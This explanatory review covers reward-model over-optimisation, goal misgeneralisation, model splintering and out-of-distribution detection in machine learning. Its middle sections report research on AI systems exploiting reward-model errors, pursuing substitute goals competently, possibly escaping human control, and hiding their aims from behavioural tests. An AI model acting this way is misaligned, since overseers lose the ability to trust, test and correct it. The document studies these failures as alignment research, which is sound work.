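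Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to keep the agent close to the record. A separate model proposes actions like the recorded ones, and the agent picks the highest-valued from among these and slight variations on them. Other methods leave all actions available but subtract a penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the penalised value as

Q̃(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a),

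where Q̂ is the ordinary estimate and Γ is large where data are scarce. In the example with tested and untested actions, a penalty of two standard deviations lowers the best tested action from 1.65 to 1.45 and the best untested one from 2.54 to 0.54. The search then chooses a tested action. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds the caution into training, and proves that under certain conditions the learned values fall below the true ones.

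*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that, with such a penalty, the recorded data need to cover only one good way of acting. Without it, the guarantees require data on every way of acting the method might consider.

The penalty can make the agent miss good actions nobody has tried. An untested action with a true value of 3 would, on average, score 1 after the penalty and lose to a tested action that scores 1.45. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one classic form of pessimism amounts to assuming that every unrecorded action earns the lowest possible reward, and proposes a method without this built-in pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the use of such penalties to whether an agent can collect more data. If it can, overrating unfamiliar actions is useful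 because it leads the agent to try them.

### Reward models and falling quality

The same problem arises when developers train a language model against a reward model, a network trained on preference labels to score answers as a substitute for human judgement. As training raises the score, the true quality of the answers often rises for a while and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

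*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the classic measurements of this effect. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a six-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

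They measured how far optimisation had moved the model with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and is back to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. More labels and larger proxies gave better gold scores.

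Simple noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise from a bell curve of the same width, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy score, and would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must take another form. Errors that grow as answers move away from the labelled comparisons would fit the result, as in the example where untested actions beat better tested ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimisation can shift a model towards answers that were rare or absent in the preference data.

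### Evidence from newer models

The fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

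In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. A judge with 32 billion parameters provided the gold-standard ratings. Under one specially trained judge that reasoned before choosing between two stories, the story-writing model's gold-standard rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Under the same judge without that training, the rating ended at 542.

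The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers trained with the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and a check with another gold judge was inconclusive. Accuracy on fixed examples evidently doesn't show how a judge will perform on the stories that optimisation produces.

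Making a reward model larger doesn't by itself remove its weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the reward model. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, but the largest model did worse than several smaller ones. Some attacks succeeded more often than not. For example, when the exploit was to remove expressions of uncertainty, one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time.

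### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance between the scores.

All these rules depend on the models making different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of J judges as

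σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

where σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 50%. Judges trained on the same comparisons have the same sparse regions, and they may fill them in the same way, as the image networks did when all ten random initialisations led to sorting by colour.

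Disagreement between judges can reveal some errors, but if all the judges overrate the same answer, their scores look the same as if the answer were good. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that enlarging an ensemble whose members share a bias brings the result closer to what scores highly under the biased reward.

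In a test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers from a small model. Choosing by the judges' average gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than choosing by a single judge. They also tried five other ways of choosing, but none was measurably better. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so choosing by the average still missed most of the problems where a correct answer was available.

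Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead penalise answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network on a language model's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The predictions should be poor for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. The table shows the share of correct answers at the best number of samples, followed by the share with 512 samples:

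| How they chose the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet the penalty also helped on harder mathematics and on a varied reasoning test. On those two, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked best. This result reflects the weakness of the reward model as much as the strength of the penalty, and probably wouldn't hold for tasks where the best answers are unusual.

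### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Finding one also means searching for an input with a high score, but for a wrong class. The search can change every pixel at once, so it isn't limited to images that a camera might produce.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of these numbers, as it is within one region of a ReLU network, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.01 from each number typically moves the logit by about 0.04. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up and the logit rises by about 15. Testing the network on random noise would be very unlikely to reveal a change this large.

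One explanation is that ordinary photographs hardly vary in such directions, so the labels barely constrain the network's response to them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that the network is responding to real patterns in the data, which predict the label well but which people don't perceive and small changes can destroy. In one experiment, the researchers altered images until a network assigned them to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. A new network trained on these images could still classify ordinary photographs, even though the training labels looked wrong to a person.

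On this view, the network learned the pattern from the labels, just as the skin-lesion classifier learned to rely on ink. Other researchers have questioned how much this account explains. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the fragile patterns are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are not useful in the way natural features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to an individual network.

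Adversarial examples that exploit bugs fit the account of errors in sparse regions most directly, but those that exploit real patterns can also lie where there is little data. Shape and fine texture nearly always matched in training, so the labels don't settle which should count in a picture with the shape of a dog and the fine texture of a cat. The same is true of a red square when the training data contains only red circles and green squares. The search finds the dog-cat picture because the network's choice differs from a person's.

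### When a search stays near the data

Best-of-n sampling can make a rare kind of answer at most n times more likely. If a language model gives such an answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples contains it is at most np, so the chance of selecting it is no higher. If the reward model makes large errors only on answers that the language model gives one time in a million, choosing among 100 samples will select one of those answers at most once in 10,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the already altered model, and a rare answer can become the usual one. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL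 divergence.

A short search is enough only if good answers are already fairly common. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a chosen standard. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as C/n, where C measures how rare the desired answers are. If they make up 5% of the model's output, C is 20. The other part grows as ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. Drawing more samples reduces the risk of missing the good answers but raises the risk of choosing one that the reward model overrates.

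Huang and colleagues also developed a more cautious sampling method, whose guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of sampled answers, n, grows. With a weak reward model and 8,192 answers per problem, best-of-n lowered a small model's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, their method had no advantage, raising accuracy by 12.4% compared with 13.1% for best-of-n.

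More labels extend the safe range, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't bring further gains and risks exploiting errors. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the limit by only about 41%. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fit well, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise, though in some tests log M without the square root fit almost equally well.

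These figures assume that all the labels are collected before the search. Labelling the answers that the search finds adds data where the errors are, just as an agent gets data on an overrated action by trying it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, each time collecting new preferences on the latest model's answers and retraining the reward model. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, and keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

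## The argument from sparse training data to misaligned behaviour

Over-optimised language models mostly produce bad stories and wrong answers. Many alignment researchers worry that similar gaps in training could lead a much more capable system to do serious harm, and to do it skilfully. They usually give their reasons piecemeal, but the pieces fit together into an argument with five premises:

1. Training signals about conduct cover few of the situations that a capable system will meet.
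2. In the other situations, the training data leave its conduct open.
3. What fills the gap need not match what the designers want.
4. The system stays competent in those situations.
5. Ordinary use and optimisation bring it into them.

If these premises all hold in the same situations, the system may competently do something that nobody specified. A system that misbehaves only where it is also incompetent is much less of a threat.

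### Gaps in written rules

Companies describe how they want their models to behave in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and these documents shape the training labels. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how much guidance such documents give when good principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph guaranteeing, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

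Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and a language model scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers built every scenario to force a conflict and rewrote many of them so that the user leaned heavily towards one side.

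Models from different companies may also disagree because the companies want different things. The researchers therefore looked separately at five OpenAI models, which share one published specification, and had three judge models check the answers against it. The judges rated all five answers as non-compliant or ambiguous in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. When five quite different answers all seem to break the specification, the problem is probably in the specification itself. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions but should also restrict dangerous information. If a request has both legitimate and harmful uses, helping may breach one principle and refusing may breach the other.

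The judges often disagreed about what the specification required. Each pair gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. The judge o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed it for leaving out well-established science.

Some gaps are deliberate. The same specification allows a model to act like a "conscientious employee" and politely push back when a request seems to run against the user's interests. A permission like this leaves the decision to the model, much as the C committee deliberately left some behaviour undefined. Other gaps are accidental, because the writers didn't foresee a case or didn't notice that two principles conflict.

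Counting disagreements can't distinguish the two kinds of gap. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer. Zhang and colleagues treat this difference as a sign that the specification lacks detail, but its writers might be content to let models choose what else to offer.

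*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or are underspecified, annotators and training algorithms have substantial discretion over which answers to rank higher. Deliberate gaps also matter to the argument, because a model's judgement in a case without labels depends on what it learned from other training data.

### Situations that developers cannot label

Better writing would fix some of these gaps, but developers can't collect labels for every kind of situation. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Suppose an AI has a real opportunity to escape human control. Its developers need it to decline, but they can't test whether it will without risking an escape. They have to train and test it in safe situations and hope its good behaviour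 carries over.

Other situations would be safe to test but are impractical to create. Carlsmith's examples include finding out how an AI would act if someone had really cured cancer, and training it on large numbers of tasks that each take months. Fewer tests are also safe as systems improve. For example, a system that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on computers that would have contained a weaker one.

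*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes covering more of these sparse regions by training models directly on decisions such as whether to evade human control and how to run the world if the chance arises. It warns that this training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

The premise about coverage is therefore well supported if "cover" means having labelled examples of the same kind of situation. It is weaker if "cover" means influencing behaviour, because training on a few million tokens of ethical advice improved Claude's behaviour in scenarios that looked nothing like the advice.

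### What labels leave open and what fills the gap

Underspecification gives reason to expect that training labels don't determine how a model behaves outside the data they cover. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude from this that standard testing can't give adequate assurance of safety for widely used general systems. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate underspecification in language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two models on the same chats, in which an assistant expressed preferences for certain cheeses. Beforehand, one model had trained on documents that explained the preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After fine-tuning, each model generalised according to the value in its own documents.

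The cheese chats left open which value the model should adopt, but the earlier documents largely settled it. The premise that data leave conduct open is therefore much stronger for behavioural labels than for everything a model has read. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the effects of harmful fine-tuning fade with distance from its data. If the effects of good fine-tuning fade in the same way, conduct will depend more on what the model learned in pretraining the further it is from the labels.

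Designers might hope that a model trained on one good value would pick up the rest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured what actually happens. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained four base models on individual values, and tested the results on more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be a model's score for some value before training on a different one, and a′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The effect is

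(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap and counts as 0.5, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects before training, for the 49 values on which they had trained models with two different methods. The similarity between two values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The researchers measured that similarity with a text-embedding program, so a thoughtful person might do better. The best predictors used the model's activations when it applied the values in context, and reached 0.45. No predictor based on similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects are not. The wording of a specification is evidently a poor guide to which values will rise and fall together.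 Liu and colleagues also cite work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

### Model splintering

A value that a model has learned well can still become ambiguous when circumstances change. Stuart Armstrong, a former Oxford researcher who later worked at the company Aligned AI, calls this model splintering. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Concept Extrapolation* that most human concepts refer to collections of features that normally occur together, and that a concept splinters when those features no longer occur together. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably followed. Heart surgery made it possible to stop a patient's heart without these effects, so a police AI that used the old definition would arrest transplant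 surgeons.

Suppose a classifier learns from photographs of black cats and white dogs, all correctly labelled. Let C(x) be 1 if the animal in photograph x is black and 0 if it is white, and let S(x) be 1 if it has the shape of a cat and 0 if it has the shape of a dog. The classifier could compute its score for "cat" as

αC(x) + (1 − α)S(x),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much colour counts. Every value of α fits the training photographs perfectly, but the choice matters for other animals:

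| Animal | Score for "cat" | Label if only shape counts (α = 0) | Label if only colour counts (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 1 | Cat | Cat |
| White dog | 0 | Dog | Dog |
| White cat | 1 − α | Cat | Dog |
| Black dog | α | Dog | Cat |

Image networks tend to rely on colour more than shape, so an ordinary classifier will probably label the white cat a dog. Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept to new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Here, the classifier would keep both the colour rule and the shape rule as candidates and detect that they give different labels for the white cat. It could then request the correct label from a person, and that one label would determine which rule to use.

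A photograph contains far more than two features, so the method needs some way to find the candidates that matter. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes images that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could rely on any curve of either digit. If new images show a zero above a one, the useful question is whether the top or the bottom digit should determine the classification. The method can identify these two candidates without labels for the new images, because the images show that the top and bottom digits no longer match.

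In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on the game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. Their algorithm used 50 new levels, with the coin in random places and without receiving any rewards, to produce two candidate goals. A person compared pictures representing the two goals and chose the right one. After further training on that goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for a simple policy of always moving right. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice between them, collected it in 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary and the company tested it on only one game, so the result shows that the idea can work but gives little evidence of how widely.

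### Whether splintering is anything new

Critics have asked how splintering differs from ordinary distribution shift. Franklin and colleagues describe it as a variation of out-of-distribution behaviour, but one critic used the cats and dogs example to argue that the two should be kept apart. When the white cat appears, the classifier's features and parameters are the same as before, and only the pictures have changed. The critic would reserve "splintering" for cases where a system revises its own model of the world. The shift from Newtonian physics to relativity is an example, because physicists had to revise the concept of mass although the universe had not changed.

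The distinction matters for prevention because engineers can guard against unfamiliar pictures by monitoring the inputs, but to guard against revisions they could stop a system from changing the features that define its goals. Armstrong replied that insights about one case may apply to the other. He places both on a continuum that runs from recognising a repainted car to changing one's whole view of what exists.

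For the cat classifier, the idea of splintering seems to add little beyond underspecification except a proposed response. It adds more when human concepts no longer clearly apply. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a hypothetical AI chief executive, trained to maximise a company's share price, that switches production to semi-sentient teddy bears made partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans further production and the company closes. The shareholders own the only existing bears, which are excellent companions and bring them great prestige, as the AI had planned.

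Many people wouldn't already have a view on this. If asked for a label, they would give one, but it might depend on whether they first thought of pets or of slavery. Collecting more labels can record the views people already have, but people would still need to form new ones.

### Competence without the intended goal

The gap is dangerous only if the system remains capable inside it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the coin game, they moved the coin from the right-hand end of the level to random places after training. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

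"Goal" here is a summary of behaviour, and several summaries may fit. The agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though further tests favoured "move right". In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem, following colour instead of shape. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

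Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some other goal must match the intended one in training but differ from it later. They argue that nearly every real task meets both conditions, but that these aren't sufficient, because inductive bias may still favour the intended goal. In the coin game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, although someone first had to realise that the coin's position mattered.

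An agent that fails while still acting competently can do more harm than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert that always did so. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which usually does little harm. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles well but followed its partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties.

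### The "aligned or benign" conjecture

These agents were still in fairly familiar surroundings. Perhaps a system trained towards an aligned objective will lose its skill as well if it is far enough from its training data to lose its good conduct. The forum post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* calls this the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture". If the conjecture is true, the premises about bad defaults and lasting competence can't both hold in the same region.

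The post takes the idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that gradient descent can make a part of a model intelligent only if training exercises that part. A failure that is both harmful and intelligent would therefore have to rely on parts that also run on the training data. But Christiano added that these parts might behave badly under different conditions, so the conjecture is stronger than his argument supports.

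The post's author already had a doubt, which was that a network might have components that are very good at particular tasks, and that a situation new to the whole system might still give each component familiar inputs. A soldier who changes sides, for instance, keeps the ability to fight. One reply accepted that any working machinery must have been active in training, but denied that it would therefore pursue the same goal elsewhere, citing the experiments on goal misgeneralisation. Another argued that both skill and alignment rely on abstractions that may stop holding outside the training data, and that nothing guarantees that the abstractions behind alignment will last as long as those behind skill.

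The coin agent shows that the conjecture does not hold in general, because the agent was competent and pursued the wrong goal. A weaker version seems right, because the agent with the flipped view lost its skill. The greatest danger would then be at intermediate distances from the training data, where a situation is familiar enough for the system to act effectively but different enough that the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different actions. Nobody has measured how wide that range is for large language models.

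### How a system reaches uncovered situations

Heavy use alone makes rare situations occur often. If a service answers a billion messages a day, a situation that arises once in ten million messages comes up about 100 times a day. Optimisation adds to this by selecting inputs and answers that a model overrates, as in over-optimisation against reward models.

A system's own success can also change its surroundings. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world where shields protected it from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experience without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

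Another agent learned continuously while cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at cutting always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it cut down almost all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers changed the environment so that trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down and could never recover. This is a small-scale example of Carlsmith's problem of having no room for mistakes. Carlsmith limits the argument, however, by pointing out that an AI has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will actually encounter, not in every conceivable one.

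### Decent defaults from human text

Unlike the game-playing agents, which started with no knowledge of people, language models start with a great deal, and one objection to the argument is that this knowledge leads them to behave sensibly where training data is sparse. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, an observer can predict the model's behaviour in a new situation by asking what the Assistant would do. For example, if the Assistant dislikes answering harmful requests, it will probably also dislike being retrained to answer them.

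This extends the persona account of emergent misalignment to assistants in general. It would also explain why emergent misalignment disappears when users in the training prompts ask for insecure code, since writing it on request suggests obedience rather than malice. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition or resentment, which would make it easier to look for. They are unsure how complete the account is, and in particular whether a model might have goals apart from those of any character.

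Human-like defaults can be bad. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished remark about its secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock motive from stories about AI takeover. They think nothing in its later training would have encouraged this goal, so it probably came from the pretraining text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of such text by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then gave each model scenarios with two options, one aligned and one misaligned. The second column of the table covers topics on which they had written extra training documents, and the third covers topics on which they had not:

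| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics with extra documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the models pretrained on ordinary text favoured the aligned option only weakly. Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and the benefit persisted through later training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AIs also chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary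 one.

These questions differ greatly from real use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to get similar effects from the same documents in a different model. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model worse on questions close to the documents' subject, but the effect tended to disappear after training in step-by-step reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on the good documents scored about the same as models trained on the bad ones. Li and colleagues, by contrast, report that training on documents about a specification substantially reduced misconduct in agentic tests. Pretraining text can supply defaults, but developers can't yet rely on them to persist through later training or to carry over to tasks with tools.

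### Whether values generalise as skills do

Another objection is that the simplicity bias that helps networks solve new problems might also help honesty or kindness generalise. Emergent misalignment and Claude's improvement after training on ethical advice both suggest that language models carry traits well beyond the subjects they were trained on. Liu and colleagues also found that different base models represent similarities between values in much the same way, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, so the relations between values may be fairly stable across models.

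Nate Soares argued early on for the opposing view in a post about what he calls the "sharp left turn". Armstrong summarises this as a point when capabilities become much easier to generalise than values. Others have since explained why the pressure towards competence might not extend to values.

Training improves a model's skill more reliably than its values, partly because almost any task rewards skill. If developers set up a training environment badly, a model may not learn what they intended, but it will probably still get better at something. Even cheating a good checking system takes skill. Good values improve a model's score only when the labels reward them accurately, and labels often contain errors. If raters prefer flattery to sincerity, for example, a sincere model will score worse than a flatterer.

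The other reason is that a model is less likely to correct a bad value than a false belief after training. If a model has learned the false rule that logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2 and uses it to design a bridge, the calculations will conflict with other results, and a capable model can trace the mistake. A model that has learned to be kind and also to make people depend on it may notice the second tendency, but no calculation fails because of it. Whether the model tries to remove the tendency depends on the values it already has. It might want the values its designers intended, but they would first have to instil that wish.

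This explains well why errors in values could last longer than errors in skill, but it doesn't show that such errors are common or that they lead to disaster. The example of flattery concerns wrong labels more than missing ones. The argument about feedback bears more directly on sparse regions, because in a situation without labels a model can still learn from the outcome that its plan failed, but not that its aim was wrong. The evidence that traits spread widely doesn't settle the dispute either, since bad traits have spread as readily as good ones.

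### Evidence and analogy

Researchers have direct evidence for parts of every premise. The evidence is strongest for optimisation, where they have repeatedly measured the fall in quality, and for the claim that labels do not fully determine behaviour. The evidence about gaps in specifications comes from conflicts that researchers constructed. Researchers have found many examples of substitute goals in small systems and some in large language models, but the clearest cases of a system competently pursuing the wrong goal come from simple games. No experiment has shown all five premises holding together in a highly capable system that then caused serious harm.

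Analogies fill much of that gap. Langosco and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Carlsmith offers an analogy for the other side: he is confident that his best friend, Bob, wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though Bob has never had the chance. Neither comparison is close, because evolution had no designers who could inspect the result and add examples, and trust in Bob draws on long experience of how people behave.

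Carlsmith thinks experiments could partly replace such comparisons. Developers can test an AI on a vast range of safe inputs, change one detail at a time, and see how different kinds of training alter the results. He thinks it plausible that AIs will soon undergo far more behavioural testing than even people in positions of great trust do. Such testing would help most if the AI behaved the same way whether or not it had a real opportunity to do harm, but an AI trying to hide its aims might not.

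## Detecting inputs from sparse regions

Developers can test a model only in situations they think of. In other situations, a detector can check each input as it arrives, so the system can decline to answer or ask for help when an input looks unfamiliar. The detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually judge detectors by their AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

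### Output confidence

The simplest detector for a classifier uses the largest of its class probabilities,

s(x) = max p(c | x),

where the maximum is over the classes c, and flags inputs for which s(x) is low. This works when a network drifts towards the best constant guess on unfamiliar inputs. It fails when the logits move apart instead, as they do far from the data in a ReLU classifier.

*Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019) gives an example from robotics. A classifier learned to use readings from two distance sensors to predict whether a wall-following robot was turning sharply right. The training readings covered only a small part of the possible range, but the classifier was also very confident outside that part. Its accuracy was almost 100% on the training data and 66% on the test data.

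*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better classifier wouldn't fix the problem with using confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. Confidence measures how clearly an input belongs to one known class rather than another, and an input can belong to none of them. Detectors that rely on confidence can therefore reject familiar inputs and accept unfamiliar ones. For example, photographs that show several objects come from the training distribution, but classifiers are unsure how to label them. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes, as about ordinary photographs. In tests of 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted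 more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

### Distance in representation space

Distance detectors measure how far an input's representation is from those of the training examples. Besides the distance to the k-th nearest example, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely the data spread in each direction:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the mean of the training representations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records the spread of each feature and how features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each feature's difference from the mean by that feature's standard deviation before computing the ordinary distance.

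Suppose two uncorrelated features have a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a point's score is its distance from the mean after each feature is divided by its standard deviation. The point (3, 0) scores √(3² + 0²) = 3. The point (0, 10) scores only √(0² + 1²) = 1, although its ordinary distance from the mean is more than three times as large, because a difference of 10 in the second feature is much more common than a difference of 3 in the first. The score also doesn't depend on the units, because switching from metres to centimetres multiplies both a height difference and the standard deviation of heights by 100.

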